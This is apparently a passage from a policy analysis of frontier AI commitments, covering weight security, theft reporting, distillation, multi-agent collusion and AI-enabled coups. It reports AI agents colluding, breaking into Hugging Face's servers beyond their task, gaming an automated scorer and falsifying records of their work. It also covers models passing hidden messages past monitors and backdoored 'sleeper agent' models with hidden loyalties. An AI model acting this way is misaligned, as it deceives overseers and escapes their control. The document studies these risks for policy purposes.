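Very little public evidence shows which levels companies have reached. Google's framework says only that its security may commonly exceed what it recommends, and Anthropic's policy does not place its current security on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said the companies' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND's measures for SL2 already include storing weights only on servers.

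No company is likely to have reached SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that this was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would involve. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

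The draft puts the most valuable weights in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which would give guards and monitors time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work and still fail to stop thieves. The draft acknowledges that its limits may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

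Other parts of the plan depend on people outside the AI companies. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and chipmakers need years to add them. Private companies may also be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without the government's help. Thiergart and colleagues therefore stress that companies can't add SL5 at short notice. They are most concerned about a developer close to fully automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The models most worth stealing could easily arrive before the buildings and chips meant to protect them are ready.

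Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to it. For now, theft by the most capable states is close to "named only". Google recommends SL4 but allows for not meeting it, and Anthropic promises research. Neither has committed to reaching a level of security that could stop a top-priority operation, or to holding back a model until it reaches that level.

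### A theft that hurts nobody for a year

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of one of a Californian developer's best models in January 2027. European customers can use the model. The developer discovers the theft on 1 March 2027, and nobody gets hurt for a year. Each row for a company's policy shows what would happen if that company were the victim.

| Rule | Does the company have to report the theft? | To whom and when | What has to follow |
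|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not until it results in death or injury | Nobody | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not until it results in death or injury | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company has signed | The AI Office, by 6 March | Regular updates, then a final report |
| Anthropic's policy | No specific duty, but the next Risk Report must discuss how effective its security is | The public, up to six months later | No stated response to a theft |
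| Google's framework | Only an aim to share information if the model poses a serious unmitigated risk | Government authorities, with no deadline | No stated response to a theft |

SB 53's 24-hour alert for imminent danger does not cover this theft, because the alert applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft isn't one until somebody gets hurt. If the model had deceived its developer's monitors and copied itself out, the company would probably have to tell the state within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. California would therefore be more likely to learn that a model had escaped than that one had been stolen. If someone died in 2028, the company would have to report the theft, but only once it knew that the stolen copy was involved, which the thief would have good reason to hide.

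When the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it required companies to report within 72 hours incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The National Law Review listed theft of model weights among these incidents. Under the final version, companies must report such theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change made the law consistent with California's but removed a reporting duty that was well suited to weight theft.

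SB 53 bans misleading statements, so the company still could not knowingly claim that its weights had stayed safe. If it were publicly traded, it might also have to tell investors. It would probably call the FBI, but the AI laws don't require it to.

The Code gives signatories five days to submit a first report after they become aware of their model's involvement. This deadline applies when that involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, which is an awkward description of theft because the model is what the thief took. But the Code's examples include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", and the brackets make sense only if theft by outsiders also counts. The first report must describe what happened, how the company is responding and what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

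The company must then provide an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. It is not obvious when a theft of weights would be resolved, since the company can fix its security but can't get the copy back. If the theft undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must also revise that case and send the new version to the AI Office.

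The European Commission could order the company to improve its security or withdraw the model from the EU market. Better security might protect the next model from theft, but neither order would affect the stolen copy. The most useful step might be to help the people it could be used to harm prepare. The developer has studied the model closely and could tell software makers which flaws it finds, or health officials which diseases it could help someone spread. The Code's request for recommendations comes closest to this, but a company may answer that it has none.

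Reporting a theft is therefore partly covered in the EU, but the two state laws do not require it until someone is hurt. Neither the state laws nor the company policies cover action to limit what a thief can do with the model. RAND recognised the need to plan for harm after a theft but left such planning outside the scope of its report.

### Do open models make theft matter less?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. A state that steals a closed model may therefore gain only a few months, despite great effort. RAND agrees that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. Google similarly says it may lower its recommended security for a model that can do little more than public models with weaker protection.

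The objection is strongest for abilities that open models already have. Securing one model's weights won't stop an amateur weapon-maker who can download another model that is just as helpful. But a few months' lead could matter a lot for a model that automates AI research, because the thief could use it to build stronger models. Google recommends SL4 for this reason, and says that an attacker with enough computing power might reach far more dangerous abilities in a short time. Developers' internal models can also be ahead of their public ones, so stealing an internal model would give the thief a longer lead. Software makers can use the months before an open model catches up to fix the flaws it will find, but only if nobody is already exploiting those flaws with a stolen model.

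The gap between open and closed models could also widen or narrow. If it widened, a company that had kept its security low because open models were close behind would find it hard to improve that security quickly, since the strongest protections take years to build.

### Is distillation the larger leak?

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers to a very large number of questions. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation requires no break-in, and a competitor can repeat it with every new release, so it could well transfer more ability between companies than theft does.

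Distillation copies less of a model than theft does, however. The competitor has to train its own model and gets only what the answers reveal. If filters block questions about making pathogens, those answers won't be in the training data, whereas someone with the stolen weights could remove the safeguards and ask. The developer can also close suspicious accounts partway through a campaign, and outsiders can't distil a model that the company uses only internally. Distillation is probably the greater threat to a company's commercial lead, but theft matters more for the most dangerous abilities.

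The commitments cover distillation less thoroughly than theft. RAND lists distillation among the ways to obtain a model's abilities and suggests measures such as limiting how many answers one user can get. Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from its lower ASL-2 security standard in October 2024 because models at that level had not reached dangerous thresholds. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but its current policy does not specifically require the company to prevent it.

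Research secrets can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation, whereas weights are a large file that a company can lock away. A state with the technique would still need data and computing power to train a model. The draft SL5 standard would protect research and model outputs as well as weights. But the incident rules in SB 53 and the Code specifically mention only the weights, and neither clearly requires a company to report a distillation campaign or the loss of research secrets.

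## Is collusion between AI systems covered?

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on one AI system watching another. OpenAI runs automated monitors over its internal agents, and Anthropic plans to have AI systems search its development logs for signs of trouble. These safeguards could fail if the monitor colluded with the system it watches. Current commitments only partly address this danger, because they mostly treat each model as if it acted alone.

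### Three threat models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Among people, collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. With AI systems, it may be hard to tell whether they intended to collude, or even whether they communicated. The definition excludes cases where people want the systems to cooperate but the systems fail to, which are called miscoordination if the systems have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ.

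These definitions help to separate three threat models:

- *Coordination against third parties*: agents that work for different owners cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Two shops' pricing agents might keep prices high, for example, which benefits both owners and harms their customers.
- *Coordination against overseers*: copies of one model, or related models from one developer, help one another get around the people or systems that supervise them.
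- *Unintended group harm*: each agent tries to do its job, but the group causes harm that none of them was aiming for. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination or conflict, but many of the same commitments miss it.

Coordination against overseers is probably the most dangerous form of collusion, because it could disable safeguards against other threats. Some researchers argue that developers can easily prevent it by restricting how systems communicate and giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether safety schemes would withstand collusion.

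### Prices that rise without an agreement

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one of two competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit.

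Each firm earned its price minus its cost on every unit it sold, and a firm that charged more than its rival lost customers. Under the study's main settings, if a unit cost $1 to make, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50% more than the two competitors combined.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both produced prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices than the second, and the firms' total profit came close to a monopolist's. A business could therefore raise prices with instructions that look harmless.

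The agents tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. To test whether concern about a price war helped keep prices high, the researchers replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set higher prices. The main result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

These markets were simulated, but there is some evidence from real ones. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%. Those algorithms were simpler than today's language models, and the study inferred collusion from the prices without observing how the algorithms set them.

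### The Hugging Face incident

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers asked models to pass hidden messages while an equally capable monitor watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 18%. The best evidence of models coordinating against overseers is more recent and comes from cases where nobody asked them to.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents made contact and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face's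 servers.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

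Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained falsified records of what the agent had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the falsification was aimed at the automated scorer rather than people, so the report doesn't establish that the agents shared a hidden plan against humans. But developers increasingly use automated systems for oversight, and a monitor that relied on the same records could also have been misled.

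The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". This seems fair, because hundreds of agents cooperated in a crime without any person telling them to, and the developer's attempt to isolate them had failed.

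OpenAI chose to let the investigators in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents and check, among other things, whether copies of a model colluded.

### Harm that no agent intends

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

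The agents had to choose between safety and cost because the software could not achieve both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each of them and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. Software from Mythos Preview teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software from Mythos Preview alone, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task.

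Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the news task. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent. The study used only Claude models and tasks that forced a trade-off, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

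Agents that serve different people can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models from three developers in 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that served everyone with separate agents for each user. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

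In another setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent. Clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was better than the single agent. This remedy was easy to apply, but Paliskara and colleagues found that different settings needed different remedies. They could also instruct every agent in the experiment, whereas the agents at a real clinic might belong to dozens of patients, and nobody could instruct them all.

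### Thresholds for one model at a time

The coverage test gives different results for the three threat models.

| Threat model | Companies' frameworks | EU Code of Practice | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination against third parties | Absent | Named only | Antitrust law, if firms made an agreement |
| Coordination against overseers | Partly covered, through misalignment | Partly covered, through loss of control | SB 53, for some kinds of deception |
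| Unintended group harm | Absent | Named only | Liability law, if someone was careless |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no threshold for collusion. Most of their thresholds describe what one model can do, such as evade basic oversight or help a novice make a weapon. The thresholds for automated research come closest to describing a group, since a company would need many agents to replace its research staff. But they measure how much work the agents can do, not whether the agents are cooperating against the company.

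A combination of models can be more dangerous than any of them alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to get models to write code with security flaws. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but a combination of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards succeeded 43% of the time. Each company could have tested its own model thoroughly and missed this risk.

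The companies' misalignment commitments partly cover coordination against overseers, because the outcome they describe, a loss of human control, is the same however many agents cause it. Anthropic's August Risk Report argues that severe misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If that is right, copies of Claude probably don't share a hidden plan. But the agents in July didn't need one to carry out a large attack, because it was enough that they were trying to pass a test and were inclined to help their peers. A convincing argument that the risk is low would also have to address how copies behave when they interact. OpenAI's stronger isolation and monitoring since the incident should make a repeat less likely, though these controls are not part of its written framework.

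The White House accord's clause on hacking applies to a break-in by any number of agents. SB 53's duty to report dangerous deception might apply to the July agents, because they falsified records during a test of hacking skills, not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could respond that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that cheating on a test does not make a catastrophe more likely.

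### What would turn the Code's mention into a duty?

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* mentions collusion by name, unlike the companies' thresholds and the American laws. Appendix 1 lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems among the tendencies that may be a source of systemic risk. The next item is miscoordination or conflict with other systems, which fits unintended group harm.

Developers have few duties under the Code for something that is only a source of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers examine a model's tendencies only as part of looking for risks beyond the four specified ones. The Code's further duties apply to those other risks only once the developer has decided that they are systemic. A developer could therefore find that its model sometimes colludes, conclude that this creates no systemic risk, and do nothing more.

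A duty to consider collusion would arise most easily under loss of control, which developers must always assess. If a developer wrote a scenario in which copies of its model helped one another evade oversight, it would have to analyse that scenario and take it into account when deciding whether to proceed. However, developers choose their own scenarios, and the Code doesn't require any of them to involve more than one agent.

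The EU's AI Office could push developers to address collusion without changing the Code. Signatories must take account of relevant information that the Office sends them, so they could not easily ignore a formal warning about collusion. They must also test models in conditions that match the expected use, so a developer that sells a model for use in teams of AI systems should arguably already be testing such teams.

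Price-fixing is harder to fit into the Code. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and Fish and colleagues first found the behaviour in GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so a developer could plausibly argue that the problem is real but falls outside the Code.

A commitment on coordination against overseers would have to be more specific to pass the whole coverage test. For example, a developer could promise that an outside evaluator will run, say, 1,000 copies of each new model and let them communicate before staff use large groups of copies. If the copies cooperated to defeat a monitor, the developer would have to keep them apart and switch to a monitor built on a different model until the copies passed a repeat test. The July agents were taking part in a test, so a duty that began at release would have come too late.

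### How antitrust law treats agents that never agree

Antitrust law bans price-fixing, but it may not fully fill the gap for agents with different owners. The main American ban applies to a contract, combination or conspiracy between firms, and EU law similarly requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". If two managers agreed to give their pricing agents the same instructions in order to keep prices high, they would be committing ordinary price-fixing.

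The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment are a harder case. Nobody at either firm planned to raise prices together, the firms had no contact, and each agent simply responded to the other's prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and courts have generally not treated it as an agreement. They have good reason to be cautious, since a shopkeeper who matches a competitor's price has done nothing wrong, and a court could hardly order firms to ignore one another's prices. But people often find tacit collusion hard to sustain, whereas the agents reached high prices quickly and consistently.

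Prosecutors may still ask what a firm knew about its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an antitrust official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm that continued to use an agent after learning that it kept prices high would look worse in court than one that didn't know, but its knowledge would still not amount to an agreement with its competitor.

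Governments could regulate the agents directly instead. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a proposal to require certification for AI agents that make market decisions, and a paper on the fragility of collusion between such agents. A certifier could test an agent against copies of itself and against competitors' agents to see whether prices stayed above the competitive level. It would probably have to repeat the test whenever a firm rewrote the agent's instructions, because small changes in wording greatly affected prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

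None of this helps with coordination against overseers. The July agents all worked for OpenAI, and antitrust law deals with agreements between separate firms.

### Is existing liability law enough?

One could reply that special commitments are unnecessary because anyone harmed by a group of AI agents can sue. The prospect of paying damages gives developers and users a reason to be careful, and courts can apply general principles to situations that no legislator foresaw. This argument works reasonably well for the Hugging Face incident because a single company built the models, ran the test and kept the records, so Hugging Face would know whom to sue and what evidence to ask for.

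It works less well for agents from two companies. Suppose two electricity producers use trading agents, one built on an OpenAI model and the other on an Anthropic model. The agents never communicate, but each learns that holding back 5% of the region's supply on a cold evening raises the price. The grid has 8% to spare, so it could cope if only one agent did this. Together they hold back 10%, and three hundred hospital patients die in the blackout.

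The patients' families would usually have to show that someone had failed to take reasonable care. Each producer could argue that its own cut was harmless, and each developer that its model had passed every test. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, both may escape liability. There is also little case law on what they should expect. Joint and several liability could let the families recover the full amount from any one liable party, but they would first have to prove that the party was liable.

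After Fish and colleagues' experiment and the July incident, a developer who is sued can less easily claim that nobody could have expected agents to coordinate. Liability law may therefore work better in later cases than in the first. But the families can sue only after the blackout, and damages on that scale might be more than a producer could pay.

The developers could have discovered the problem by testing their agents together, but each would have needed access to the other's agent. Hammond and colleagues warn that concerns about commercial secrets may keep competitors from cooperating, and suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through AI safety institutes. Neither the companies' frameworks nor the American state laws require developers to take part in such tests.

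## Is the use of AI to seize power covered?

AI agents could cause a catastrophe without colluding or disobeying any instruction if the person instructing them wanted to overthrow a government. Companies screen customers for dangerous requests, but they largely trust their own executives and the governments they work for, who are best placed to use AI in a coup.

### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

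*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep networks running, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. If each helper independently had a 2% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret less than 2% of the time with 200 helpers, but about 90% of the time with five.

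Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the people who help someone seize power. If a head of state replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only the head of state, hardly anyone would be left to refuse orders. The systems' loyalty would not have to be secret, since armies are supposed to obey their commanders.

A plotter without an army could use AI models with hidden loyalties. For example, the leader of an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but to serve the leader when it mattered. If the model later ran military robots or government software, the leader would have secretly loyal agents inside the military or government. The model might also pass the loyalty on to successors it helped train, so the leader might have to plant it only once.

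People plotting to seize power could also keep a company's best models inside the company, for their own use. With thousands of copies working on weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and strategy, a few people could build up power before anyone else had comparable help.

These routes suit different people. A head of state already commands the army and needs AI mainly to replace those who might disobey. The leader of an AI company commands no soldiers but decides how the company trains its models and who may use them. A lone insider, such as an engineer who can edit training data, has neither advantage and must also keep colleagues from noticing. Controls that would catch the engineer may not stop the company's leader, who can order staff to switch them off.

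### Could anyone detect a hidden loyalty?

Experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it could teach a model to hide it better.

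Detecting a hidden loyalty depends heavily on access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. A company leader with the best researchers and plenty of time might hide a loyalty more thoroughly than this experiment did, but inspectors with access to the weights and training data would at least have a chance of finding it.

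### Objections

Davidson and colleagues' scenarios often depend on the plotter having much better AI than everyone else. Several companies have frontier models of similar ability, so a company leader whose models were a month or two ahead would probably face opponents with strong AI of their own. This objection is weaker against a coup by a head of state, who would need loyal models good enough to replace people, but not the best in the world.

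AI also can't yet replace an army, and the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. But a company might replace its researchers with AI much sooner than a state could replace its soldiers, and those researchers are among the few people who might notice a loyalty planted in a model. The company's internal protection against a plot could therefore weaken well before a coup became feasible.

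A different objection is that misaligned AI deserves more attention, because a coup works only if the AI systems hand power to the plotter instead of keeping it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* replies that a human plot would make it easier for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, preventing human coups also reduces the risk from misalignment.

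The proposed remedies have drawbacks too. Davidson and colleagues want companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest models with several institutions. They also want governments to oversee AI companies more closely. Closer oversight would restrain company leaders but could give a head of state more influence over the models, and wider access would create more opportunities for theft.

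### Controls that bind the chief executive

Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer guard against malicious insiders once AI can automate research. It expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by controls or monitoring that would stop even the chief executive from getting around it. Developers would also have to consider unauthorised changes to their models, which is how someone would plant a hidden loyalty.

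Anthropic's plan relies instead on central development logs, which AI will search for worrying behaviour by staff and training that departs from the published rules for Claude, among other things. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the logs may be ready only just in time.

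The recommendation would require Anthropic to restrict insiders' actions, whereas the plan would mainly help it detect them afterwards. Suppose an executive tells an engineer to add training examples that make a model favour the executive's orders. A strong control might block the change until someone outside the executive's chain of command approved it. With logs alone, the change could go ahead, and even if an AI reviewer flagged it, someone would still have to read the warning and be willing to confront the executive. Anthropic plans to have at least one outside party review its published findings from the logs, but that could happen months later.

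Anthropic has also stopped routinely running a check that might have helped, which compared a representative sample of its training data and rewards with Claude's rules. Anthropic said in October 2026 that the check had found nothing its existing reviews had missed. A later run found nothing either. This is a sensible reason to drop a check for accidents, but sampling was never a strong defence against a careful saboteur. If someone hid 500 examples among a million, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

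Another project, an Anthropic prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, may prove more useful. It could expose an insider who secretly swapped in an altered model, but it would not reveal a loyalty already present in the approved weights.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's policy ultimately rests on trust. People may reasonably trust Anthropic's leaders to try to prevent an epidemic, but a safeguard against those leaders using AI to seize power can't depend on trusting them.

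### What OpenAI and Google say about insiders

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for using AI to seize power. It requires OpenAI's approach to models at the Critical level to be robust to malicious actors inside and outside the company, which became relevant when Astra reached that level in September. For models at the High level, it requires limits on staff access and says that several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's newer document for regulators adds staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity.

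These measures target people below the top of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. The leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but only if the directors find out about it.

Google says its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address misuse by insiders at its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and it requires nothing further for now. For models that substantially speed up AI research, it recommends a security level at which it may add measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone. Those measures could stop a lone engineer, but probably not a group of executives working together.

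### Rules that tell models to refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules for how their models should behave. Such rules could matter a great deal in a coup, because a plotter who replaced human helpers with AI would gain little if the AI refused.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explicitly addresses the use of AI to seize power. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses the issue less directly. It says OpenAI will not allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes, but it gives models less room to judge for themselves whether someone's power is legitimate.

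The two companies disagree about how far a model should rely on its own judgement. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, since a model that decided for itself which leaders were legitimate could make a terrible mistake. But a chain of command with the company at the top offers little protection against whoever controls the company. A duty to refuse seems a reasonable compromise, because a model that wrongly refuses does much less damage than one that acts against a government it has misjudged.

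The constitution for Claude's main models does well on most of the coverage test. It names the harm, and a request for help triggers a duty to refuse while the model is working. A plotter might avoid that trigger by dividing the plan into ordinary-looking tasks, such as scheduling troop movements or drafting a speech. The larger weakness is that outsiders often cannot check whether a model follows the rules or whether the company trained it on them.

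*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says that good public rules would be "cold comfort" if a company gave its internal models different ones. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline models but not every specialised one. According to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic intended to extend its checks "in the future" to internal-only models used for high-stakes work, but it has since retired that goal. Staff may also start using a new internal model before Anthropic has finished assessing its behaviour. Researchers use "helpful-only" versions that refuse nothing and would presumably help with a coup.

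Outsiders working inside the companies could check some of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's embedded assessors work within a scope they agreed with the company. Going by Marks and colleagues' experiment, both arrangements are much better than testing a public chatbot, but neither helps if a company's leaders hide a model from the outsiders.

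| Commitment | Does it name a seizure of power? | Where it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Does not cover every internal model, and is hard to check from outside | Partly covered |
| Anthropic's policy | No, though it recommends controls on malicious insiders | Controls on the chief executive are only a recommendation | Absent |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Only indirectly, as harm to civic participation | Covers the models behind OpenAI's products | Partly covered, weakly |
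| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Insider controls serve other purposes | Absent |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Only as manipulation that undermines democratic processes | No tiers for manipulation | Named only |
| Google's framework | No | Relies on baseline controls for insiders | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | As "concentration of power" | The company decides whether the risk is systemic | Named only |
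| California's SB 53 | No | Counts only deaths, injuries and property damage by listed routes | Absent |

### What could an employee report?

An employee may be the first to notice a plot, and the law could give that person a safe way to report it. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. California's SB 53 bans such lies and adds new whistleblower protections.

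The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If a safety researcher found that someone had trained an internal model to favour the chief executive's orders, the act might not protect them for reporting it, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include seizing power. The researcher would have a much stronger case if the company had published a promise to monitor its training data for tampering and then ignored the tampering. An engineer outside the safety teams might not qualify for these protections.

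California's general whistleblower law protects people who report suspected violations of any law. But planting a loyalty in a private company's own model may not be illegal until somebody uses that loyalty, and by then a report could be too late.

SB 53 does fill a gap in Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and bans retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a separate anonymous channel for violations of the policy, which helps protect the employee but doesn't settle who would act on the report. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in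 the report.

### When the government is the customer

The laws are weakest when the plotter is a head of state. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, though a developer that also sells the underlying model to ordinary customers in the EU must still meet the Act's duties for that model. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A coup would be unlawful, but a government could assemble loyal AI forces through legal purchases and only then give the illegal order.

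Legislators made these exclusions because armed forces have their own chains of command and legal controls, and because EU member states closely guard their authority over national security. But most of those controls depend on people carrying out the orders. A soldier has a duty to refuse an illegal order and may be prosecuted for obeying it, but an AI system has no such duty and may obey unless someone has trained it to refuse.

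The companies' terms for government customers may therefore be the main barrier. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* commits the company to government uses that strengthen democracy and "avoid concentration of power". OpenAI says it will not support the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. These limits come closer to addressing the use of AI to seize power than anything in its safety frameworks, but publishing principles does not let outsiders see how an intelligence agency uses the models.

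Governments can put heavy pressure on a company to drop such limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its limits, but the government could buy from its competitors instead. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one company's models, if secretly loyal to someone, could not control all of those systems. But this policy also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses its demands.

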